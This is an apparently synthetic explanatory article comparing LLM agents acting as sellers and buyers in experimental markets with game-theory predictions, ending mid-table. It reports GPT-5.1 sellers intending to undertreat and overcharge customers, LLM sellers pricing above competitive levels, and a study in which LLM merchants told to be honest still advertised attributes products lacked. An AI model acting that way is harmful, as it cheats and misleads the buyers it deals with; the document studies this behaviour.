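# Large language model agents as sellers and buyers, compared with the predictions of economic theory

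## What theory predicts for sellers and buyers, and how LLM agents are tested against it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from text and produces text in response to instructions. An LLM agent is an LLM that is given a role, instructions and a record of past events. Other software carries out its answers as decisions, such as setting a price or making a purchase. Since 2023, researchers have put LLM agents into small artificial markets as sellers and buyers and compared their choices with the predictions of game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Markets suit this comparison because theory often yields an exact price once the experimenter fixes the costs, the number of sellers and what the product is worth to buyers.

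Firms have begun to hand pricing decisions to large language models. In 2025 Anthropic let its Claude model set prices in a small real shop, and Delta announced that generative AI was setting some of its domestic fares. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) cite both cases in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, add Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. They also quote a US Justice Department official who told an antitrust conference in 2026, "'The model did it' is not compliance."

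### Two sellers, one product

In a simple example, two sellers, A and B, offer the same product. Each unit costs a seller 2. Ten buyers each want one unit and value it at 10. Prices are whole numbers. The buyers all choose the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand.

Suppose both sellers charge 10. The markup, which is the price minus the seller's cost, is 8, so each sells five units and earns 40. If A drops its price to 9, all ten buyers switch to A, which earns 70 while B earns nothing. B's best reply is to charge 8 and earn 60. If they keep undercutting each other by 1, A earns 50 at a price of 7, then B earns 40 at 6, A earns 30 at 5, and B earns 20 at 4. A can then earn 10 either by matching the price of 4 and selling five units at a markup of 2, or by charging 3 and selling ten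 units at a markup of 1. If A charges 3, B can do no better than match it, because the next price down is equal to cost.

| Rival's price | Profit from matching it | Profit from going 1 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 70 |
| 7 | 25 | 40 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 |

So the undercutting stops at 3 or 4. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant can gain by changing only their own, and "both at 3" and "both at 4" each fit that definition. "Both at 2" also fits, even though the sellers earn nothing there, because a seller who alone raises its price loses its customers and still earns nothing. A common price of 5 is not an equilibrium, since either seller could earn 20 instead of 15 by cutting its price to 4. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, give the general rule that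 with *n* sellers, a shared price *k* steps above cost is an equilibrium only if *k* ≤ *n*/(*n* − 1). Two sellers can therefore price up to two steps above cost, and three or more sellers only one. If prices move in cents instead of whole units, all of these equilibria are within two cents of cost.

For a single period without coordination, theory therefore predicts a price from 2 to 4, which is the competitive price in this market. Prices of 5 or more are supracompetitive. A price of 1 loses money on every sale, so a profit-seeking seller has no reason to post it.

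Each sale creates a surplus of 8, the difference between what the unit is worth to the buyer and what it costs to provide. The price only divides this surplus. At a price of 3 the buyer keeps 7 and the seller 1, and at 9 the buyer keeps 1 and the seller 7. Surplus is lost when a sale doesn't happen, and whether it happens depends on the buyer's outside option, which is what the buyer earns by not trading. In the markets in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), a buyer who stays away earns 1.6. If our ten buyers had the same option, they would reject a price of 9, which leaves them only 1. The highest whole-number price they accept would fall to 8, and each sale would add 6.4 to what the buyer and seller would have had without it. In markets for expert services, where buyers cannot judge what they need, fear of fraud can keep them away even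 at prices that look affordable.

A competitive price can be above cost. If the two products differ a little, a seller who undercuts wins only some of the rival's customers, so sellers stop cutting prices before they reach cost. Fish and colleagues use a market of this kind, in which a unit costs 1, the single-period equilibrium price is 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.92. An LLM seller that charges 1.47 in this market is pricing competitively, even though its markup is almost half its cost.

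### When the same sellers meet again

Real sellers face each other day after day, and what theory predicts then depends heavily on whether they know when it will end.

Suppose A and B know they will meet exactly sixteen times. In round 16 they have no later rounds to consider, so they undercut each other as before. Restraint in round 15 therefore gains them nothing, because they will undercut each other in round 16 regardless. The same reasoning applies to round 14 and every earlier round. Erlei and Meub use this argument, called backward induction, to predict that sellers in their sixteen-round markets will behave as they would in a single round, even if buyers can recognise a seller who cheated them earlier.

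The argument works only if the last round has a single possible outcome, and the whole-number market above has several. In a two-round version, both sellers could charge 5 in the first round, then 4 in the second if neither has undercut and 2 if one has. Undercutting gains a seller 5 in the first round but costs it 10 in the second, so both keep their price at 5. With finer price steps, such threats are too small to matter much.

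Without a known last round, the prediction changes completely. Let both sellers charge 10 for as long as both have always done so, and drop to 3 forever after the first cut. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Write δ for what a unit of profit in the next round is worth to a seller now. Staying at 10 earns 40 every round, while cutting to 9 earns 70 once and 5 in every round afterwards. Staying is at least as good when

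40 / (1 − δ) ≥ 70 + 5δ / (1 − δ),

which works out to δ ≥ 30/65, or about 0.46. A seller who values next round's profit at half of today's will therefore leave the price at 10. The same seller would also leave it at 9, 8, 7, 6 or 5, if that were the price the two had settled into. This is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it well before anyone published it: among sufficiently patient players, repetition can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, high prices included.

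Bichler and colleagues point out that the theorem establishes which prices can last, but not which of them a given pair of sellers will reach. Neither high nor low prices between LLM sellers can therefore refute it, so researchers mostly still use the single-period equilibrium as their benchmark in long experiments and report how far above or below it the agents end up. It also matters whether the agents know when the market will end. Fish and colleagues ran their markets for 300 periods, but their prompt doesn't name a last period, so backward induction has no starting point.

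### What an LLM agent in a market consists of

Fish and colleagues build the sellers in their experiment in the usual way. In every period, software sends the model one long prompt. The prompt first tells the model, in lay terms, to set prices that maximise the user's profit in the long run. It then gives the cost per unit, a price above which no customer will buy, and a log of up to 100 past periods showing the agent's own price, sales and profit and the competitor's price. Because the model retains nothing from one call to the next, the prompt also includes two short files of plans and insights that the model wrote in the previous period. It ends with a form where the model enters its observations, new plans, new insights and a price, given as "just the number, nothing else". The software reads the price, does the same for the other seller, computes how much each sells, and adds the results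 to the log.

One of their sample prompts, from period 10, lists a cost of $1 and a ceiling of $4.51. In the previous round, both sellers charged $1.80, and the agent sold 40.83 units for a profit of $32.66. In its notes, the agent recommends staying $0.25 to $0.50 below the competitor. The prompt doesn't include the demand formula or the fact that the competitor is also a machine. The model doesn't change between periods, so anything an agent learns about its market comes from the prompt.

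LLM buyers are tested in a similar way. Erlei and Meub gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the rules of the market, calling sellers "Player A" and buyers "Player B" to avoid loaded words, and checked its understanding with comprehension questions. Each buyer then saw the prices of four sellers and either chose a seller or left. Erlei and Meub also varied the objective prompt, a sentence that tells an agent what to aim for. By default they left it out. In the other versions, it told the agent to maximise its own payoff (self-interested), to care only about fairness between the two sides (fairness-seeking), or to maximise the joint payoff (efficiency-seeking).

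Researchers choose each of these parts, so "GPT-5.1 charges too much" is a claim about the whole setup, not the model alone. Bichler and colleagues vary whether agents see the raw log or a summary, and whether they see the rival's price. Some of their agents name one price each period, while others assign probabilities to 21 possible prices and then wait 25 or 50 periods before deciding again. Such changes can determine whether prices end up near the monopoly level or near cost.

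An LLM's answers also depend on chance. It draws each piece of its answer at random from weighted candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. Erlei and Meub set it to 1, Bichler and colleagues mostly to 0.7. The effects of chance can build up over a market, since an unusual price in period 3 enters both sellers' logs and can affect every later price. Researchers therefore repeat the markets. Erlei and Meub ran 50 single-round markets for each of twelve combinations of market rule and objective prompt, 600 in all, and 15 markets per condition when the game lasted sixteen rounds. Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets for each of their two main prompts. When they compared the resulting prices statistically, they counted only one seller per market, because two sellers who react to each other are not independent observations. Bichler and colleagues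 ran each market that mixed different kinds of LLM agents only once, and they present those runs as illustrations, not estimates.

Running more markets reduces only the error due to chance. Fifty markets run with one wording of the instructions give a good estimate for that wording alone, and Fish and colleagues got substantially different prices by changing a few lines of the instructions.

### Three senses of following the theory

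In the simplest sense, an agent matches the theory when it chooses the predicted number. Keppo and colleagues, who built their agents on the open model DeepSeek-R1, found that the agents' prices were within 5% of the theoretical price, both for a monopolist and for two sellers competing in a single period. This accuracy may not hold in other settings. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had firms choose how much to produce and invest. Against an opponent that always played the equilibrium, their LLM firm experimented for a while and then settled on the equilibrium values. Against another LLM firm, prices rose above the equilibrium level. An agent can also reach the predicted number through recall. Teo (2026) argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that for textbook games a model retrieves the published solution instead of working it out from the payoffs.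 If so, a seller that posts 3 in the example above may only be repeating the textbook result that competitors price just above cost. This is a hypothesis, but it gives a reason to distrust success on famous games.

An agent may instead set the wrong price but still change it in the predicted direction when conditions change. If the cost in the example rises from 2 to 5, the equilibrium prices rise from 2, 3 and 4 to 5, 6 and 7. A seller that raised its price from 6 to 9 would be wrong both times but would have responded to the cost increase as predicted. Keppo and colleagues use their repeated-game model only to predict which changes should lower prices, not by how much. As predicted, agents told to care about long-run profit charged more than agents told to care about the present. Fish and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-4, adding the remark that earlier profit is always preferable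 to later profit. This should make high prices harder to sustain, but the average price barely changed, going from 1.689 to 1.685.

The most demanding sense is reasoning about the other side's incentives. For example, a mechanic might earn a profit of 1 on a cheap repair and 4 on an expensive one. A customer who thinks about the mechanic's incentives will expect him to recommend the expensive repair, and will judge the offer with that in mind. A customer who looks only at whether the prices are low will sometimes make the same choice, so the two are hard to tell apart unless an experiment combines low prices with bad incentives for the seller. Erlei and Meub's markets include such offers, and their LLM buyers responded mostly to the price level.

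Bichler and colleagues treat the reasons an agent writes down as one more kind of behaviour rather than as proof of why it acted, because those reasons can be incomplete or false. Fish and colleagues used a better test. They rewound finished runs to an early period, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose again. It set substantially higher prices than it had with its original notes. Writing down a concern about price wars therefore does affect the price, whatever is happening inside the model.

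### Why people are the second benchmark

The predictions above assume participants who calculate correctly and care only about their own payoff. People in laboratory experiments often do neither. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A self-interested responder should accept any positive amount, but Teo notes that people frequently reject offers below roughly 30%. In price-setting games, theory predicts that two sellers are enough to bring the price down to about cost. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* surveys several studies in which two human sellers competed less and earned more than larger groups did. Erlei (2025) writes in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* that human markets for expert services often work better than theory predicts, partly because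 sellers are more honest and buyers more trusting than self-interest would make them.

A gap between LLM agents and equilibrium is therefore hard to interpret by itself. It might be peculiar to the models, or any group of students might have behaved the same way in the same market. Teo compiled a table of fifteen relevant studies. In one of them, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. People cooperated 37% of the time, and theory predicts zero. In guessing games that reward thinking several steps ahead, LLMs came closer to the theoretical answer than people had. Teo sees a striking consistency across the table, which seems too generous, since the models were further from equilibrium than people in the first result and nearer in the second. Much of the table also relies on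 abstracts and gives few usable magnitudes.

Teo's more useful contribution is to separate two failures that are easily confused when we ask only whether an agent is human-like. An agent may fail to find the theoretical answer, or it may find that answer in a situation where people would not. The first failure matters to a firm that wants a profitable pricing agent, and both matter to a researcher who uses LLMs as cheap substitutes for human subjects. Telling them apart requires a theoretical prediction and human data for the same market. Erlei and Meub have both because they reused the design of a 2011 laboratory experiment by the economists Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, with almost the same payoffs.

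## Predicted prices and markups when the buyer cannot judge what is needed

A driver whose car has broken down knows that something is wrong, but not whether the engine needs oil or has to be replaced. If the mechanic fits a new engine and the car runs again, the driver still can't tell whether oil would have been enough. Economists call such a service, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, a credence good. Medical treatment and taxi rides through an unfamiliar city are other examples.

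The seller can exploit the buyer's ignorance in three ways. Undertreatment means giving too little to solve the problem, overtreatment means giving more than the buyer needs, and overcharging means billing for an expensive treatment after giving a cheap one. The buyer is certain to notice only undertreatment, because the problem remains, as when a car still doesn't run after a repair.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, worked out when prices alone will keep sellers honest. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, used the model to set up a laboratory market with human subjects. Erlei and Meub later ran that market with LLM agents.

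### The rules of the market

The market has four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer has either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. Solving it is worth 10 to the buyer. The expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and solves both kinds of problem, while the cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small kind. A buyer whose problem isn't solved gets nothing and still has to pay.

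Each seller first posts a pair of prices, {cheap treatment, expensive treatment}. Prices are whole numbers from 1 to 11, and the expensive treatment can't be priced lower than the cheap one. The buyers see all four pairs, and each picks a seller or takes the outside option, worth 1.6. One seller can serve all four buyers. For each customer, the seller then learns which problem they have, chooses a treatment and sends the bill. Customers can't back out after the diagnosis.

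If every buyer gets the right treatment, the average cost is 4 and each buyer's visit creates an average surplus of 6. The market's total surplus can therefore be at most 24 on average.

The rule in force determines what the seller may do after the diagnosis. With no rule, the seller can give either treatment and charge either price. Under verifiability, the buyer can see which treatment the seller gave, so the seller must charge that treatment's price. Dulleck and Kerschbamer illustrate this with the advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in your trunk. Under liability, the seller must solve the problem but can still charge either price.

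### With no rule, buyers pay 3 for a coin toss

The derivation starts with the seller's last decision. Once a buyer has committed, the seller can charge the dear price whatever it does, so it earns most by always giving the treatment that costs 2. A buyer who foresees this expects a solved problem half the time and the dear price every time:

½ × 10 − dear price = 5 − dear price.

The lower price doesn't matter because nobody will pay it. If the higher price is 3, the buyer expects a payoff of 2, which beats the outside option of 1.6. If it is 4, the buyer expects only 1 and leaves.

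The seller earns the dear price minus 2 on each customer. If all four sellers charge 3, each can expect one customer and a profit of 1. A seller that drops to 2 attracts everyone and earns nothing, so 3 is an equilibrium price. (All four at 2 would be an equilibrium as well, for the same reason as in the simpler market with two sellers. Erlei and Meub use the lowest price that still leaves a profit, here and under the other two rules.)

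Buyers earn 2 on average and sellers 1, for a market total of 12 out of a possible 24. The other 12 is lost on big problems, which two of the four buyers have on average. The right treatment would create a surplus of 4 for each of these buyers, but the seller instead spends 2 on a treatment that does nothing, so each big problem loses the market 6.

### Verifiability and the case for equal markups

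Under verifiability, the seller's profit on a customer is the markup on the treatment it gives, which is the price minus a cost of 2 for the cheap treatment or 6 for the expensive one. A selfish seller ignores the diagnosis and gives everyone the treatment with the higher markup. This incentive disappears only if the two markups are equal. Buyers who know the costs can work out the seller's incentive from the posted prices before they choose.

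Suppose that all four sellers post {3,7} and one of them considers something else.

| Posted prices | Markups (cheap, dear) | Treatment given | Buyer expects | Seller earns per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {3,7} | 1, 1 | the right one | 5 | 1 |
| {3,6} | 1, 0 | always cheap | 2 | 1 |
| {2,7} | 0, 1 | always dear | 3 | 1 |
| {4,8} | 2, 2 | the right one | 4 | 2 |
| {2,6} | 0, 0 | the right one | 6 | 0 |

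A seller who switches from {3,7} to {3,6} no longer profits from the expensive treatment and will give everyone the cheap one. Buyers then expect ½ × 10 − 3 = 2. If the seller stayed honest, they would pay 4.5 on average and keep 5.5, which is more than they get at {3,7}, but buyers who see that the seller will not be honest stay with the other sellers. At {2,7}, the average price with an honest seller would again be 4.5, but the seller earns nothing on the cheap treatment and gives everyone the expensive one. This always solves the problem, at a price of 7, so the buyer expects 10 − 7 = 3.

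The remaining changes keep the markups equal. A seller who moves up to {4,8} loses customers to rivals who leave them with more, and one who moves down to {2,6} wins every customer but makes no profit. No pair with unequal markups can leave a buyer with more than 4. If the seller always gives the cheap treatment, the buyer expects 5 minus a price of at least 1, which is at most 4. If the seller always gives the expensive treatment, its price must be more than 4 above the cheap price, so it is at least 6 and the buyer keeps at most 4. The prediction is therefore {3,7}, with honest treatment, 5 for each buyer, an average of 1 for each seller and 24 in total.

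The result depends on buyers thinking about the seller's incentives. If buyers looked only for low prices, a seller charging {3,6} would attract all four customers and earn 4 instead of 1, and each customer would be 3 worse off than at {3,7}.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove the general result with a different argument, which holds even for a seller without rivals. Unequal markups lead to wrong treatments, which waste money that the seller could keep by making its markups equal. For example, suppose a seller's customers accept {3,6} and expect a payoff of 2. If the seller switches to {6,10}, both markups are 4, so it treats customers honestly. Customers still expect 2, but the seller's profit per customer rises from 1 to 4. Dulleck and colleagues therefore predict {6,10} for a market in which each buyer faces only one seller. With competition, markups are lower and buyers get most of the gain.

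Some real prices look a little like this. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point to garages that set a standard time for each job and charge one hourly rate, which might mean similar margins on all repairs. In the 2011 experiment, the price pair {3,7} was less common than predicted.

### Liability and a dear price below cost

Under liability, the seller has to give the expensive treatment for a big problem. For a small problem it gives the cheap one, because this saves 4 and it can still charge for the expensive one. Every buyer gets the right treatment and pays the price of the expensive one, so a buyer's expected payoff is 10 minus that price.

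The average treatment costs the seller 4, so the lowest whole-number price that leaves a profit is 5. At that price the seller earns 1 on average and the buyer 5, for a total of 24. Buyers with small problems are overcharged in the technical sense, but they knew what they would pay when they chose the seller.

Under liability, the predicted price of the expensive treatment is 5, which is below its cost of 6. The seller loses 1 on each big problem but earns 3 on each small one, so it loses money on average only if it charges less than 4. A price below 6 is therefore not evidence of an error.

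| Rule | Predicted prices | Treatment | Each buyer | Each seller | Market total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | {any, 3} | always cheap | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiability | {3,7} | the right one | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Liability | {any, 5} | the right one | 5 | 1 | 24 |

("Any" means any price up to the dear one.)

These predictions are for the version with LLM agents, in which a seller without customers earns nothing. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* uses the same payoffs. In the 2011 experiment, a seller without customers earned 1.6, the same as a buyer who stayed away. This changes the predictions slightly, because serving a single customer for a profit of 1 is worse than having none. If all four sellers posted {3,7}, each would do better by asking for more, so Dulleck and colleagues predict that sellers randomise. Under verifiability, each posts {3,7} with a probability of about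 0.84 and {4,8} otherwise. Under liability, the dear price is 5 with the same probability and 6 otherwise. With no rule, a seller posts a dear price of 3 with a probability of 0.844 and otherwise asks for more than any buyer will pay. The predicted prices are close in the two versions, but total incomes aren't directly comparable, since idle sellers add to the total only in the human experiment.

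### An indifferent seller may cheat

At {3,7} the seller earns 1 whichever treatment it gives, so it has no reason either to cheat or to be honest. The prediction assumes that an indifferent seller gives the right treatment and that everyone knows this.

Without that assumption, the value of {3,7} to a buyer depends on what the seller does when nothing is at stake for it.

| What the indifferent seller does | Buyer expects at {3,7} |
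|---|---|
| gives the right treatment | 5 |
| always gives the dear treatment | 3 |
| always gives the cheap treatment | 2 |
| always gives the wrong treatment | 0 |

If buyers expect an indifferent seller to always give the cheap treatment, {3,7} is worth 2 to them and {2,7} is worth 3, so they prefer the seller whose prices make clear that it will overtreat. It then becomes an equilibrium for all four sellers to post {2,7}, and the market total falls from 24 to 16. Partial distrust can also cause this switch. If an indifferent seller is honest with probability *q* and otherwise gives the cheap treatment, a buyer expects 2 + 3*q* from {3,7}, which is less than 3 whenever *q* is below one third.

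Dulleck and Kerschbamer acknowledge that there are other equilibria without the assumption, supported by the belief that sellers with equal markups deliberately mistreat their customers. They consider such beliefs implausible, and note that a little guilt about giving the wrong treatment would produce the same result as the assumption. That seems a fair defence for human sellers, many of whom probably feel some guilt. It is harder to predict how an LLM seller told only to maximise its own payoff will behave, because at {3,7} both treatments give it the same payoff.

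A seller's concern for fairness can leave the buyer worse off. At {3,7}, a buyer with a small problem keeps 7 after the cheap treatment and 3 after the expensive one, while the seller earns 1 either way. A seller who dislikes unequal payoffs will therefore overtreat. Dulleck and colleagues make this point about {4,8}, where overtreatment leaves both sides with 2. A seller who wants to maximise the joint payoff always gives the right treatment at equal markups. So a seller prompted to pursue fairness and one prompted to pursue efficiency should choose different treatments at the same prices.

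It is therefore risky to call a distrustful buyer irrational. A buyer who turns down {3,7} and takes 1.6 is making a mistake if the worst it fears is a seller who always gives the same treatment, since even then it would expect at least 2. But the choice is reasonable if the buyer thinks the seller will deliberately give the wrong treatment more than 68% of the time and the right one otherwise. That belief is rather paranoid, but the posted prices don't rule it out. To show that the buyer reasoned badly, an experimenter would need to know what it expected the seller to do. Under liability, the experimenter wouldn't need to know this, because a price of 5 for the expensive treatment guarantees the buyer at least 5, and leaving gives it less whatever it expects of the seller.

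### Risk, known costs and second opinions

With no rule and the higher price set at 3, a buyer's attitude to risk can justify leaving, but beliefs about the seller can't, because the predicted treatment and bill are already the worst the buyer could get. A buyer who stays gives up a certain 1.6 for an equal chance of winning 7 or losing 3, which is worth only 0.4 more on average. The theory assumes participants are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about averages. Someone with even a moderate dislike of losses would stay out, and that choice would not suggest a failure to understand the market.

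Verifiability also requires buyers to know the seller's costs so they can calculate the markups. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this "obviously a very strong assumption". Few drivers, for example, know what a gearbox costs their mechanic. In the 2011 experiment, the experimenters met this assumption by reading the costs aloud to everyone.

The ban on backing out after the diagnosis matters mainly under liability. At a single price of 5, buyers with small problems subsidise those with big ones. If buyers could take their diagnosis elsewhere for free, a rival could offer only the cheap treatment at 3 and attract everyone with a small problem. The other sellers would be left with the big problems and would have to raise their price to 7. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that when second opinions are cheap, sellers can end up specialising in this way, and some buyers pay for two diagnoses.

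### Why reputation should change nothing over sixteen rounds

In some of Erlei and Meub's sixteen-round markets with no rule or with verifiability, buyers could recognise the sellers. Sellers' reputations were private, meaning that a buyer remembered how a seller had treated it but never learned how that seller had treated other buyers.

Under verifiability the market already produces 24 in every round, so reputation has nothing to improve. With no rule, reputation is also predicted to change nothing, by backward induction. Treating a big problem honestly costs the seller 4 more than cheating, and in round 16 there are no future customers to make up the difference. Buyers therefore pay at most 3 for the expensive treatment in that round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round because honesty there earns no later reward.

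As in the simpler market with two sellers, though, the last rounds can have more than one outcome. When all four sellers charge 3, a buyer can reward the one that treated it well earlier by returning to it, and loses nothing by doing so. Dulleck and colleagues show that this creates additional equilibria when buyers can choose among recognisable sellers and there is no rule. In these equilibria, sellers post a high price of 5 for the first nine rounds, and buyers enter because they can expect the right treatment often enough.

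The same can happen with Erlei and Meub's payoffs. Suppose that sellers charge 5 and treat honestly in the early rounds, then charge 3 and cheat in the late ones. A loyal customer yields an average profit of 1 per round in both phases (5 − 4, then 3 − 2). Suppose also that buyers never return to a seller who undertreated them, and that they expect any seller who posts a different price to cheat. A seller who undertreats a customer then saves 4 once but loses 1 in every remaining round, so honesty pays through round 11, when five rounds remain. In those 11 rounds, buyers earn 5 per round instead of 2.

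So if LLM sellers with no rule turned out to be more honest when buyers could recognise them, that wouldn't contradict the theory. The prediction that recognition has no effect is better justified for the 2011 markets that assigned each buyer a single seller at random. Buyers in those markets couldn't reward a seller by returning, and with no rule the only equilibrium in each round was no trade.

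## How LLM sellers set prices and markups in a single transaction

Erlei and Meub ran this market one round at a time, with GPT-5.1 in all eight roles. Each seller posted its prices and then decided how to treat and bill each of the four buyers before knowing whether any had chosen it. Economists call this the strategy method. It records whether a seller chose to cheat even in markets where every buyer declined to buy, which happened often.

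With 50 markets in each of the twelve conditions and four sellers per market, every condition produced 200 price pairs. The rules of the game were in a system prompt, which the model sees with every question. A second prompt told the model to "pretend like you are a participant of your specific role", to stay in character and to plan ahead. It also reminded the seller that there would be no future visits and stated whether the seller had a legal duty to solve the buyer's problem. Then came one of these objectives:

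| Objective prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Default | (left blank) |
| Self-interested | "Your only objective is to maximize your own payoff in this 1 round" |
| Fairness-seeking | "You only care about fairness between yourself and Player B" |
| Efficiency-seeking | "Your only objective is to maximize the total payoff of yourself and Player B" |

The default seller's prompt wasn't neutral, so its choices may not reflect GPT-5.1's usual behavior. Except under liability, the prompt told sellers that they were "not legally obligated to solve the problem of any Player B". This is accurate, but it draws attention to the option of cheating, and a firm setting up a real pricing agent would be unlikely to include it. The published template also ends with "Think about this objective when making your choices", which apparently stayed in place even when the prompt gave no objective.

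GPT-5.1 answered all the comprehension questions correctly, so its sellers knew the costs, the payoffs and what each rule allowed, which makes their prices more surprising.

### Predicted and observed prices

The table shows the average price pair in each condition, with the markups on the cheap and expensive treatments in brackets. Individual sellers may have posted different prices.

| Rule | Predicted | Self-interested | Default | Fairness-seeking | Efficiency-seeking |
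|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | {any, 3} | {5,7} (3, 1) | {5,8} (3, 2) | {4,8} (2, 2) | {2,6} (0, 0) |
| Verifiability | {3,7} (1, 1) | {5,9} (3, 3) | {4,7} (2, 1) | {6,8} (4, 2) | {2,3} (0, −3) |
| Liability | {any, 5} | {8,8} (6, 2) | {8,8} (6, 2) | {6,8} (4, 2) | {2,6} (0, 0) |

With no rule, all four sellers asked far too much. A buyer who expects the seller to cheat would get −2, −3, −3 and −1 from buying (from left to right), compared with 1.6 for staying away. The prediction of 3 doesn't depend on competition here, because even a seller without rivals could get at most 3 from such a buyer.

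The same prices look reasonable to a buyer who trusts the seller. If the seller treats and bills honestly, the four pairs are worth 4, 3.5, 4 and 6 to the buyer. But the self-interested and default sellers planned to cheat every customer, so they were asking prices that only a buyer who believed in their honesty would pay. Perhaps they never considered what a buyer would infer from their incentives, or perhaps they expected buyers to be naive. The prices alone can't settle which, and a seller who plays a single round never finds out that nobody came. (Without a rule, the LLM buyers avoided every seller except the efficiency-seeking ones.)

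### Markups under verifiability

Under verifiability, a seller can use its prices to show that it has no reason to cheat. Only the self-interested sellers did this, by posting {5,9}, with a markup of 3 on both treatments. (Equal markups also appear elsewhere in the table, but they carry no such signal when the seller can bill for a treatment it didn't give.)

| Seller | Price pair | Buyer expects if treated honestly | Buyer expects if always given the cheap treatment |
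|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | {5,9} | 3 | 0 |
| Default | {4,7} | 4.5 | 1 |
| Fairness-seeking | {6,8} | 3 | −1 |
| Efficiency-seeking | {2,3} | 7.5 | 3 |

For the last three sellers, the cheap treatment is more profitable, so a buyer who follows the theory should use the right-hand column. The default seller's markup on the expensive treatment is one unit lower than its markup on the cheap one. If it raised the expensive treatment's price from 7 to 8, it would no longer gain by cheating, and a buyer who follows the theory would expect 4 instead of 1. Raising a price to attract customers makes sense only after working through the seller's incentives, and the default sellers showed no sign of having done so.

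The self-interested sellers set equal markups, as theory predicts, but their prices were higher than predicted. The pair {5,9} is two steps above the predicted {3,7} and one step below {6,10}, which theory predicts for a seller without rivals. If all four sellers post {5,9}, each can expect one customer and a profit of 3. If one seller switched to {4,8}, it would keep its markups equal, attract all four buyers and earn 8.

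The efficiency-seeking sellers charged 3 for a treatment that costs them 6. They lose money whenever they treat a big problem properly.

### Pricing as if there were no rivals

Under liability, a wary buyer considers only the higher price. A price of 8 leaves the buyer with 2, which is more than the outside option of 1.6, but a price of 9 would leave only 1, so the buyer would decline. The highest whole-number price a buyer will accept is therefore 8, and a seller with no competitors would charge it. The self-interested, default and fairness-seeking sellers all charged 8, although each had three competitors.

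When all four sellers charge 8, each gets an average of one customer and a profit of 4, because the right treatment costs 4 on average. A seller that cut its price to 7 would win all four buyers and earn 12, so theory predicts that rivals will push the price down to 5.

A simpler explanation than collusion is that each seller worked out how much a buyer would pay and ignored the other three sellers, which would be the correct calculation for a monopolist. The folk theorem's account of collusion does not apply here, because in a single round no seller can punish another for undercutting. The sellers also had no chance to agree on a price.

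### Why a fair seller charges {6,8}

The fairness-seeking sellers posted {6,8} under both verifiability and liability. If the seller is honest, this is the only pair of prices that splits the gain equally for both small and big problems, because each price is halfway between the cost of the treatment and the buyer's value of 10. Curing a small problem creates a surplus of 8, and at a price of 6 the buyer and seller each get 4. Curing a big problem creates a surplus of 4, and at a price of 8 they each get 2.

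*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* predicts markups of 4 and 2 for sellers who want equal payoffs and whose buyers can see this. Everyone then trades, and each side earns 3 on average. The GPT-5.1 buyers, however, saw only the markups and not the seller's objective. Under verifiability, those markups look like those of a seller who will give everyone the cheap treatment, so they were a bad offer to a suspicious buyer, even though they would have been fair if the seller was known to want equal payoffs.

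The fairness-seeking sellers were also inconsistent. Splitting the gains equally when the seller treats the buyer honestly requires prices of {6,8} under every market rule. With no rule, though, these sellers posted {4,8}, which gives an honestly treated buyer 4 on average and the seller 2.

### What the sellers did after the diagnosis

With no rule, the default and self-interested sellers always intended to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price. Theory predicts this of a selfish seller, though the prices they set did not follow the theory. The fairness-seeking and efficiency-seeking sellers almost never intended to cheat. The main exception was that fairness-seeking sellers sometimes intended to overtreat. This fits the prices they set, since {4,8} is the pair at which overtreating a small problem gives seller and buyer equal payoffs.

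Erlei and Meub found the same division under verifiability, where the self-interested seller's behaviour is harder to explain. At {5,9} it gains nothing by cheating, and the {3,7} prediction depends on the assumption that an indifferent seller is honest. That assumption failed for this model, because these sellers intended to undertreat, which would have left their buyers with 0 on average instead of 3. A seller that compared the treatments' costs, 2 and 6, but ignored the difference in price would behave this way.

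Under liability, the default and self-interested sellers billed for the expensive treatment whenever they could. Erlei and Meub count this as dishonest, but at prices of {8,8} the label means little because the buyer pays 8 for either treatment.

Whether GPT-5.1 cheated nearly everyone or almost no one therefore depended on one sentence in the prompt. But instructing a sales agent to be honest does not always work. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), LLM merchants wrote product listings while competing for buyers. Even when they were told to be honest, 63 to 80% of their listings, depending on the model, advertised attributes that the product didn't have. No phrasing of the instruction worked reliably across models.

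The studies differ in their instructions as well as their tasks. Yang and colleagues' merchants had to be honest while trying to win sales, and the two aims conflicted. The fairness and efficiency prompts replaced the seller's aim, leaving no selfish goal to conflict with honesty. Real firms are more likely to give the first kind of instruction, because they want their agents to make money.

### An earlier model in the same market

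*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* had already tested the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same single-round market, with the same objective prompts. It covers 40 markets per condition, or 160 price pairs.

| Rule | Self-interested | Default | Fairness-seeking | Efficiency-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
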